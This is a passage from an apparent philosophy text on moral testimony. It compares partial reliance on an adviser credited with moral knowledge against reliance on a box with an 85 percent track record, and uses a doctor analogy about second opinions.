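A person may also rely on an adviser only partly because she is unsure whether to credit it with knowledge. If Priya is 70 percent confident that the adviser knows whether she may tell the sister, and thinks that it is no better than a coin flip if it doesn't know, she should expect it to be right 85 percent of the time. She should expect the same of a box that has been right in 85 percent of past cases. Tonight she would treat the two alike, but she has different questions about them. If she learned that the adviser attends to what the patient said in confidence, she might take its word on such cases from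 then on, whereas with the box she could only keep counting how often it is right.

So weighing the adviser's answer does not amount to treating that answer as knowledge, but someone can do it and still call the adviser a moral knower. Doctors call a senior colleague wise and still get a second opinion on the hardest cases. They would not call her wise if they always got a second opinion, even on easy questions such as whether a competent patient may refuse a blood test.
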